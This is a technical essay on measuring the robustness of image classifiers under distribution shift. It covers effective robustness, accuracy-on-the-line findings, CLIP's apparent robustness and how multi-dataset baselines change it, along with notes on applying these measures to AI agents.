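That looks like a success until we notice that f scored 64.1% under the same shift. The technique made the classifier more robust than its new, lower clean accuracy would suggest, and also made it worse at everything. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure. For a model f′ made by applying a technique to f, it is

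τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

They call this "relative robustness", but it is unrelated to the relative drop, so "net gain under shift" is a less confusing name. For f₁ it is 61.0 − 64.1 = −3.1 points.

Two more imaginary variants of f complete the picture.

| Model | Clean score | Shifted score | Expected score | Effective robustness ρ | Net gain τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 76.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 0 | n/a |
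| f₁ | 70.0 | 61.0 | 57.4 | +3.6 | −3.1 |
| f₂ | 80.0 | 68.0 | 68.9 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| f₃ | 77.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 | +2.7 | +3.9 |

The net gain is the same for f₂ and f₃, so the two techniques look equally good for robustness if judged by shifted scores alone. But f₂'s gain comes from being a better classifier in general, and it is slightly below the line. It is still a better choice than f, but its makers can't claim that their technique fixes this particular shift. Only f₃ has both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

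The two measures fit together exactly. Every model's shifted score is its expected score plus its ρ, so

τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is the change in score predicted from the change in clean accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. The two values are −6.7 and +3.6 for f₁, +4.8 and −0.9 for f₂, and +1.2 and +2.7 for f₃.

The formula also shows why it isn't enough to check that ρ and τ are positive. If f was already above the line, f′ can have a positive ρ that it merely inherited from f. When f is available for comparison, the change in ρ is the fairer test of a technique.

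Taori and colleagues introduce the problem with two imaginary models. Measured against the same line, model A, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, would have an effective robustness of +6.1 points, and model B, whose accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, would have −6.4 points.

### What the 204 models showed

Clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted the standard models' scores on ImageNetV2, with an r² (the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for) of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of single frames from videos. It was 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, a similar set drawn from YouTube. Taori and colleagues suspect that this lower value is due to a poor match between YTBB-Robust's categories and ImageNet's, or to the small size of the video sets (2,530 and 1,109 images).

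An r² of 1.00 is rounded, and it comes from models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, so individual models can still be slightly off the fit. On ImageNetV2, the standard models that Taori and colleagues list have ρ values from about −0.9 to +1.0. Even plain ResNet-50 networks from different training runs range from −0.8 to +0.3. An effective robustness of half a point on this test therefore means very little.

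Most techniques meant to add robustness did no better than that. Cutout, Mixup, CutMix and AugMix all alter the training images, for example by blanking out patches or blending images together. A ResNet-50 trained with one of these techniques had a clean accuracy between 77.1% and 78.6%, compared with 76.1% without them, and a ρ between −0.5 and −1.1. CutMix is a real example of f₂. The seven-model line predicts that its higher clean accuracy would add about 2.9 points on ImageNetV2. Its ρ was slightly lower than the plain network's (−1.1 against −0.8), so the actual gain was no larger than predicted.

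No model had a ρ much above 2 points on ImageNetV2, and among the more accurate classifiers the largest values belonged to models with much more training data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had a ρ of +2.1, and four networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had between +1.3 and +1.6. Any one of these values would be hard to distinguish from the scatter of standard models, but four related networks all scoring well above the line are stronger evidence of effective robustness.

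Even so, the gains are small compared with the gap that remains. Humans score about the same on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideally robust classifier would have no drop. The most accurate classifier in the study, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), was trained partly on 300 million unlabelled images. Its accuracy dropped 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 points predicted from its ImageNet accuracy.

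More data didn't reliably help, either. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images, with labels, had a ρ of −0.2, and one network in another group trained with extra data had −1.4. To isolate the effect of quantity, Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet training images, and then on only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Clean accuracy changed a lot, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't. Adding more images of the same kind is therefore unlikely to move a model off the line, though these experiments didn't test datasets much larger than ImageNet.

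### Robust on paper, worse in practice

Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images altered to fool it, gave the clearest real example of f₁. Taori and colleagues tested the method on a shift that should have suited it. They took a video frame and up to 20 nearby frames, which look almost identical to a person, and counted a classifier as correct only if it was right on every frame. The clean score is its accuracy on the central frame alone.

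On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, so their resistance to invisible pixel changes carried over somewhat to the small natural changes between frames. The models built on ResNet-50 had a smaller average effective robustness of +4.3 points, and their average net gain over a plain ResNet-50 was −8.5 points. If the plain ResNet-50 was close to the line, their lower clean accuracy must have reduced their robust accuracy by about 13 points. Two of these models had ImageNet accuracies of 57.9% and 62.4%, compared with 76.1% for the plain ResNet-50.

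On the YouTube frames, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average ρ of +3.9 and an average τ of −0.7. Adversarial training left accuracy on these frames roughly unchanged on average, and a few models improved.

For classifying video, the plain ResNet-50 is still a better choice than most of these models. A researcher might be more interested in the adversarially trained ones, because they show that a network can be unusually stable for its accuracy. Getting that stability without losing accuracy would be valuable. EfficientNet-L2 came closest, with effective robustness of +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on the YouTube frames, and the highest clean accuracy in the study.

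### From synthetic damage to natural change

The techniques worked against the image corruptions they were designed for. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, had an effective robustness of +14.2 points on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C but −0.1 points on ImageNetV2.

Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some pairings were more strongly correlated, such as resistance to adversarial attacks and stability across video frames on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, at 0.84. But no synthetic test predicted robustness to all the natural shifts well.

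Classifiers that cope well with one kind of change may also cope well with another only because they are more accurate. Taori and colleagues make this point about an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which found correlations near 0.95 between how well classifiers coped with changes in brightness, hue and colour saturation and how well they coped with video. Taori and colleagues also tested a network trained on pictures with altered saturation. It lost only 1 point when they changed the saturation of the test pictures, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

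In the same way, an agent trained on simulated timeouts might get very good at simulated timeouts and little else.

### Gains that survived

Taori and colleagues report that most current techniques gave no robustness to the natural shifts they tested. The exceptions matter because a method that explained away every robustness gain would be suspect.

On the individual YouTube frames, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures had an effective robustness of +5.4 points and a net gain of +6.3. Training on pixelated pictures or pictures with added noise also gave positive values of both. These figures are less certain because the line fits this set less well, but they are several times larger than the gains on ImageNetV2. The JPEG-trained network had an effective robustness of −0.2 on ImageNetV2, so its gain on the frames came from something specific to the videos.

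Gains were larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave one network +11.2. An adversarially trained network with an extra component for cleaning up its internal signals reached +22.7, with a net gain of +5.7. The best model trained on extra data reached +29.1. However, a billion Instagram pictures may well include many paintings and drawings, in which case these models had already trained on similar images. Taori and colleagues raised this problem but couldn't settle it.

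These sets are still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches as its natural shifts.

ImageNet-A also shows how the way a test is built can distort the baseline trend. It contains only web images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Classifiers less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line can't describe this, so Taori and colleagues fitted one line on each side of the ResNet-50. Otherwise, every classifier slightly better than a ResNet-50 would seem much more robust, only because the images were chosen for fooling a different model.

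The strongest exception came soon afterwards. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) examined more than 200 classifiers and found only three that had a clean accuracy of at least 75% and kept at least 90% of it, on average, under natural shifts. All three were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images.

This measure is a retention ratio and has the same faults, but clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap between two of the models. A ResNet-34 with 73.3% clean accuracy kept 42% of that accuracy under natural shifts. A version of CLIP, OpenAI's caption-trained model, had 75.5% clean accuracy and kept 94% of it. Under artificial shifts such as blur and noise, the same CLIP model kept only 68%.

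## Why the two accuracies line up, and when they do not

Effective robustness is only as trustworthy as its baseline trend. If ordinary models scatter widely under a shift, a model 5 points above the fitted line may be ordinary too. The ImageNet classifiers scattered very little, which is surprising because classical theory allows far more scatter. It guarantees only that the gap between a model's clean and shifted accuracy is at most some measure of the distance between the two datasets. If that distance is 0.20, models with a clean accuracy of 0.75 could score anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95 under the shift.

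### How far the pattern extends

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how common such lines are. They tested each model on fresh examples from the source of its training data and on examples from a different source, and plotted the two accuracies. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training pictures, to vision transformers, a recent type of large network. Some of the results:

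| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same categories | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
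| Wildlife photos, after pretraining on ImageNet | Photos from new camera sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | Photos from new camera sites | 63 | 0.536 |

These fits use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. As with the ImageNet classifiers, the relationship between the two accuracies was closer to linear on the probit or logit scale than in plain percentages.

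Changing a model's settings, training it for longer, or giving it anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line relating the two accuracies. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off that line. Wildlife classifiers pretrained on ImageNet formed a separate line from those trained only on wildlife images, while pretrained satellite classifiers stayed on the same line as those without pretraining.

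For some shifts, the two accuracies did not fall on a useful line. In Camelyon17, a classifier has to detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Models with a clean accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The scatter remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. For CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added, the linear fit had an r² of only 0.44, although it was 0.990 for fog, another artificial corruption.

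It's also easy to build a poor model that sits above a line. Miller and colleagues do it by mixing a good classifier with random guessing. The equivalent for an agent is giving up on half its tasks. Suppose ordinary agents follow a logit line with a slope of 1, on which a clean score of 0.80 goes with a perturbed score of 0.60. If an agent at that point abandons a random half of its tasks, its clean score falls to 0.40 and its perturbed score to 0.30. The line predicts a perturbed score of only 0.20 for a clean score of 0.40, so the agent has an effective robustness of +10 points, even though its net gain under shift is −30 points.

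### Two clouds of points

To see where a line could come from, Miller and colleagues analyse a problem simple enough to solve on paper. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a point x with d coordinates. Each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud with spread σ in every direction, one centred at μ and the other at −μ.

A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the coordinates. For a point from the +1 class, this sum follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, and the other class is a mirror image, so

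acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The probit is the inverse of Φ, which gives

probit(acc) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now the shift arrives. It moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction, and changes the spread from σ to γσ. Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

probit(acc′) = (α/γ) × probit(acc) + (β/(γσ)) × cos(θ, Δ)

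The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. Only the second term depends on the classifier, through the angle between its weights and the direction of the shift. When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a cosine typically around 1/√d, so the second term almost vanishes and every linear classifier falls almost on the line.

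Miller and colleagues simulated this with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy should score 81.5% under the shift, and one with 80% should score 72.2%. If σ is 1, the second term typically changes these figures by about 0.05 points. With only 10 dimensions, it would change them by 4 or 5 points, and the classifiers would scatter around the line. Nonlinear classifiers followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof doesn't cover them.

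Real photographs don't form two round clouds, and the fitted ImageNet lines have an intercept that this model's line lacks. The model is more useful for showing what can make the linear relationship fail, and two of its assumptions matter most.

One condition for the two accuracies to line up is that the shift preserves the shape of the data's distribution. Suppose classifier A uses a feature with mean 0.2 and spread 0.1, and classifier B uses a feature with mean 2 and spread 1. Both have a probit of 2 and a clean accuracy of 97.7%. Adding noise with a spread of 0.5 to every feature lowers A's accuracy to 65% but B's only to 96%, because the noise is large relative to A's feature and small relative to B's. Noise in proportion to each feature's spread would lower both accuracies equally. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise added to CIFAR-10 images the same covariance as the images, the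 r² between clean and noisy accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The other assumption is that the shift is independent of the classifiers. If someone who knows a classifier's weights points Δ directly against them, the cosine is −1, and the 90% classifier from the simulation falls to 65% instead of 81.5%. Conversely, a model whose pretraining data contained information about the shift could be above the line.

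### Models that fail on the same pictures

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the lines by the fact that image classifiers make similar mistakes. Their explanation does not rely on bell curves or linear classifiers.

If two classifiers with accuracies of 60% and 70% made mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of pictures. Mania and Sra checked every pair among 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that this never happened on more than 9% of pictures, and that for 76% of the pairs it happened on fewer than 5%. It was also rarer when the accuracy gap was larger. To a good approximation, a more accurate classifier gets right everything a less accurate one does, and some more.

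If three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each one correctly classifies every picture that a weaker one does, then all three are right on 60% of the pictures, only the top two on 10%, only the best on 10%, and none on 20%. A shift changes the sizes of these groups. Changes in the first and last groups move all three accuracies up or down together, so only the two middle groups can bend the line of shifted accuracy against original accuracy. If both middle groups grow or shrink by about the same factor, the two gaps in accuracy stay about equal, and the three points stay close to a straight line.

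This also requires that the shift not change the middle groups too unevenly. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the share of pictures in such groups changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, give or take less than a percentage point. Mania and Sra prove that with nested successes and a shift of this size, the middle classifier can be at most 5.5 percentage points off the line through the other two.

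Neither condition is enough alone. If the three classifiers made independent mistakes, a shift of the same size could take their accuracies from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, leaving the middle one 16 points below the line. If their successes were nested but the shift were drastic, their accuracies could go to 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle one would be 20 points above the line.

The proof explains why the trend is nearly straight better than it explains why classifiers follow it so closely. On the probit scale, the real ImageNet classifiers fall within 1 point of the fitted line, while the proof allows deviations of up to 5.5 points. In plain percentages, the largest deviation is 4.4 points, and two joined straight pieces fit almost as well as the probit line. Mania and Sra therefore think the good probit fit may be partly a coincidence. They also leave open why classifiers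 make such similar mistakes. Shared training data is one possibility, which would fit with CLIP being above the line, since CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images from other sources. They guess that CLIP's mistakes differ from those of earlier models, but they didn't test this.

### Curves and reversed lines

Both explanations fail if models become more accurate on clean data by learning something that lowers their accuracy under the shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on images of cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand, which learns to call any animal on grass a cow. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reliable sign of it. Relying more on grass raises the clean score and lowers the score on cows at the beach.

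This effect can curve the trend without fully reversing it. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In each dataset, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the shifted test had equal shares of both. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Plotting majority accuracy against minority accuracy produced a crescent, which they call a "moon shape". Along part of the crescent, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

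For example, if the majority group makes up 90% of the clean test set and half of the shifted one, a model that gets 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority right scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86% on the clean set and 70% on the shifted set. A model that gets 95% and 40% right scores higher on the clean set, at 89.5%, but lower on the shifted set, at 67.5%. Liang and colleagues found that the relation between the two accuracies bent more in datasets with spurious features, and the bend grew when they strengthened the spurious feature in a controlled experiment. Models still stayed close to the trend, so a fitted curve could serve as a baseline where a straight line would mislead.

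In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a version of the satellite dataset in which region was a spurious clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had completely memorised the noisy training labels, higher clean accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. With correct labels the trend was positive, even though the spurious clue was still there. It was weaker but still positive when training stopped before the models had memorised the noise. An experiment with coloured handwritten digits gave a similar result, with a positive trend at low label noise and a negative one at high label noise.

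Their proof for linear classifiers suggests a mechanism. To memorise wrong labels, a classifier has to put some weight on many irrelevant features. Each of these does little harm on clean data, but when a shift pushes many of them in an unlucky direction, their effects add up to a wrong answer. More training data means more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear experiments with noisy labels, larger datasets raised clean accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy, so someone who measured only clean accuracy could easily mistake the result for progress.

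Miller and colleagues found an r² of 0.984 on the same collection of satellite images, so whether a line appears depends on how the models were trained as well as on the test.

Reversed trends also occur without the noise that Sanyal and colleagues added. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the tumour images of Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer many times for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer with a training method that pushes copies of the last layer to rely on different features, which spread the models over a wider range of accuracies. In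 some cases shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy and then fell. Teney, Oh and colleagues also found reversed trends of varying strength in four of five further datasets.

Teney and colleagues show how earlier studies missed these reversed trends. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical smear, with nearly equal clean accuracies and widely different shifted ones. Researchers who discard every model with a less than excellent clean score likewise see only a thin slice of the plot, in which no trend could show. Teney and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common reversed trends are.

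Models with the same clean accuracy can also differ systematically in shifted accuracy. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) examined over 20,000 models to compare two families of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's adjustment separately, while simpler ones do not. Among models matched on clean accuracy, those trained with the simpler optimisers had higher shifted accuracy on 11 of 12 tasks. The relation between the two accuracies also varied by dataset: on some, shifted accuracy rose by a steady amount with each extra point of clean accuracy, and on others the gain grew or shrank.

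### Is a clean line a bad sign?

Some researchers now regard a tight linear relationship between the two accuracies as a defect in a benchmark. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*) argue that if models with higher clean accuracy always do better under a shift, the shift can't penalize reliance on spurious features. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and show that the linear relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the linear relationship. They recommend looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, that break old associations.

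This is awkward for effective robustness, which works best as a measure where the baseline trend is tight. If this argument is right, a tight trend means that the test leaves out one of the main things robustness is supposed to protect against. But the criticism only applies to robustness against spurious features, and a deployer may face other shifts, such as the ordinary differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. A model can also stand out from a tight trend, as CLIP does on ImageNetV2.

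Clean and shifted accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on a large subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Across models, clean and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an optimisation program to search for the subset of test images with the lowest correlation, and found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

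A trend can point down on about three quarters of the images and up on all of them if it rises steeply enough on the rest. Suppose the larger subset holds 77% of the images. A model that gets 60% right on that subset and 50% on the remainder has an overall accuracy of 57.7%. A second model that gets 58% and 80% has an overall accuracy of 63.1%, even though it does worse on the larger subset. In the X-ray data, the subset where the trend points down included patients with pleural conditions (problems with the lining of the lungs) and with an enlarged central chest area.

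A program that searches for a bad subset will probably find one, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on another. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups came from different families of network. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the most often misclassified images. Wrong labels could still contribute to the reversal, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. The evidence would also be stronger if the team had described the bad subset in advance and then found the same reversal in new X-rays.

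With a correlation of −0.3 as the threshold, these subsets reached about half of a set of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, kept correlations of 0.62 or higher on the selected subsets without task-specific training. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling these models robust on that basis, because the models' training data may have included the test images, or both test sets may be equally unlike that data.

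Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks built around spurious features often give conflicting results. The best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, was the second worst on NICO++.

### What agents need before anyone fits a line

A trend for one agent perturbation is no evidence of a trend for another. Fog and random noise are both artificial corruptions of the same pictures, but fog gave an almost perfect line and random noise didn't. Timeouts and renamed fields are at least as different from each other. Each needs its own plot of clean against perturbed scores, and if the points don't lie close to a line, an effective robustness figure for that perturbation is close to meaningless.

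An injected fault can also move agents off the line in ways that a mild natural shift may not. Suppose three agents solve 60%, 70% and 80% of a benchmark, and each solves every task that the weaker ones solve. The extra tasks that the best agent solves all depend on one search tool. If the perturbation disables this tool and none of the agents finds the workaround, the scores become 60%, 70% and 70%. The middle agent is then 5 points above the line through the other two, and the best agent looks fragile, although all three are equally bad at coping with a broken tool. The best agent loses more because the fault affects the tasks that separate it from the weaker agents. Comparing agents on tasks with similar tool use would reduce the problem.

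Noise tuned to damage one reference agent, like that of Wang and colleagues, is riskier still. In the two-cloud model, this corresponds to pointing Δ against one classifier, which pushes that classifier and any with similar weights below the line. If agents behave the same way, the reference agent and others like it will look less robust than their clean scores predict, because of how the testers made the noise. Leaving the reference agent out of the comparison would help, but would not remove the similar agents.

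Testers can check whether agents' successes are nested by counting, for each pair, the tasks that the weaker agent solves and the stronger one fails. Ideally they would count over several runs, since agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the count is high, Mania and Sra's argument gives no reason to expect a line.

The choice of agents matters as much as the choice of fault. A study limited to leading models, all with clean scores between 0.80 and 0.90, would cover too narrow a range of scores, the problem that misled earlier work on Camelyon17. Including weaker agents widens the range, but an agent that is weak because of an old model may fail differently from one that is weak because of a poor scaffold, and the two may not fall on the same line.

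## Which models set the expected score

Effective robustness, or how far a model's score exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts, depends on which models are used to make the prediction and which test measures clean accuracy. Both choices were uncontroversial for the standard classifiers that Taori and colleagues used. These had all trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so they defined the trend, and ImageNet's test set measured clean accuracy. CLIP made the choices difficult because it learned from different pictures.

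### CLIP's lead

An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 fixed labels. CLIP learned to match web pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and under natural shifts. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, so it should score about 70% there. The line fitted to seven ordinary classifiers predicts 64.4%, which gives CLIP an effective robustness of about +6 points. None of Taori and colleagues' 204 classifiers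 was much above +2 on this test.

Radford and colleagues then trained a new final layer for CLIP on labelled ImageNet pictures. Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly. The new version gained on ImageNetV2 but lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Most of its effective robustness disappeared, mainly because its higher clean accuracy raised the expected score.

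### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear which one made it unusually robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching items together and pushes others apart.

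Earlier experiments with smaller training sets had already counted against size.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on these pictures with the captions, the way CLIP was trained, and another with ordinary labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

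They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the web pictures and removing nearly all the language. They first trained a model on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, without using the captions. They then trained it on 1.7 million of the photographs that a simple word search had matched to ImageNet categories. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

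Other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Some prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect.

The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures used in training. The evidence for it is good, because the same pictures gave similar robustness with and without captions, and changing the pictures changed the robustness. But it doesn't show what web pictures have that ImageNet lacks. They might teach a model something general about objects, or they might include the kinds of pictures in the shifted tests.

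Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these possibilities for drawings, paintings and other renditions. They found that at least 7.9% of a 200-million-picture version of LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, were renditions. They then trained CLIP models on either 57 million pictures that were almost all natural photographs or a random 57 million from the same collection.

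| Training pictures | Average accuracy on natural photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random selection | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

The photographs-only model matched the others' effective robustness on natural photographs but had much less on renditions, so a large part of CLIP's advantage on drawings came from training on drawings. Copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data explain much less of it. Radford and colleagues searched for such copies and found that they rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

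### One clean test or several

CLIP was trained on different pictures, so it's unclear why ImageNet should supply its clean score. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M. When ImageNet was the clean test, the YFCC models did better on ImageNetV2 than their clean scores predicted, but when the clean test was made of held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models did better than predicted.

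Two hypothetical models show why this happens. Model I was trained on ImageNet and scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on web pictures. Model W was trained on web pictures and scores 50% on ImageNet and 60% on web pictures. Both score 50% under some shift. If we measure clean accuracy on ImageNet, model W looks robust because it starts 20 points lower than model I but matches it under the shift. If we measure clean accuracy on web pictures, model I looks robust for the same reason.

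Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted score from both clean scores. If x is accuracy on one clean test and y is accuracy on the other, the expected score is

β(x, y) = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b))

An ordinary regression finds the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. On the logit scale, the baseline is a plane instead of a line. For the imaginary pair, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with b = −0.2 give expected scores of 50.5% for I and 50.1% for W, so neither looks robust.

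The regression needs models with many combinations of the two clean scores, so Shi and colleagues trained models on random fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of both. For ImageNet and a 15-million-image sample of LAION, this gave 107 models, 14 of them trained only on LAION.

| Shifted test | r², ImageNet score only | r², both clean scores | Effective robustness of LAION models, ImageNet score only | Same, both clean scores |
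|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

Averaged over the four tests, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. The method also worked fairly well on models that were not used to fit the regression. Average effective robustness for downloaded LAION-trained CLIP models fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though it was still 7.49 points on ImageNet-R.

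Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. I would make the narrower claim that the CLIP models' shifted scores are about what we'd expect from models that do this well on both ImageNet and web pictures. If the LAION test contains drawings, as the LAION collection does, then it partly measures the skill that helps on ImageNet-R, and controlling for it removes a real advantage from the comparison. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) instead measures only shifts away from ImageNet and finds most zero-shot CLIP models clearly more robust than supervised ones. Both results can be right, because someone who wants a classifier for photographs and sketches is asking a different question from a researcher testing whether CLIP's training method adds anything beyond its data.

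Fitting a plane can also hide a real robustness advantage. The gap between a model's two clean scores largely indicates which data it was trained on. If every LAION model had a real advantage of the same size, the regression could fit that advantage as an effect of the gap, giving those models an effective robustness of zero. Including models trained on mixtures makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

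Shi and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. It requires knowing what data every model was trained on, which excludes models with private training data, including OpenAI's original CLIP. It assumes that the clean tests are closer to each other than to the shifted test, and that models trained on the same data follow a line. Each additional dataset requires training more models. It's also unclear how to define the training data of a model whose weights someone has edited or averaged after training.

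The shifted test can favour one group of models too. ImageNet-Hard keeps only pictures that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. This selection disadvantages models related to CLIP and also picks up mislabelled pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 32% of the benchmark's ImageNet pictures have no correct label. Correcting the whole benchmark raised the effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models from −3.7 to +2.1 points, but two AI judges made many of those corrections. On the half that people had relabelled, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4.

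### Robustness that fades with training

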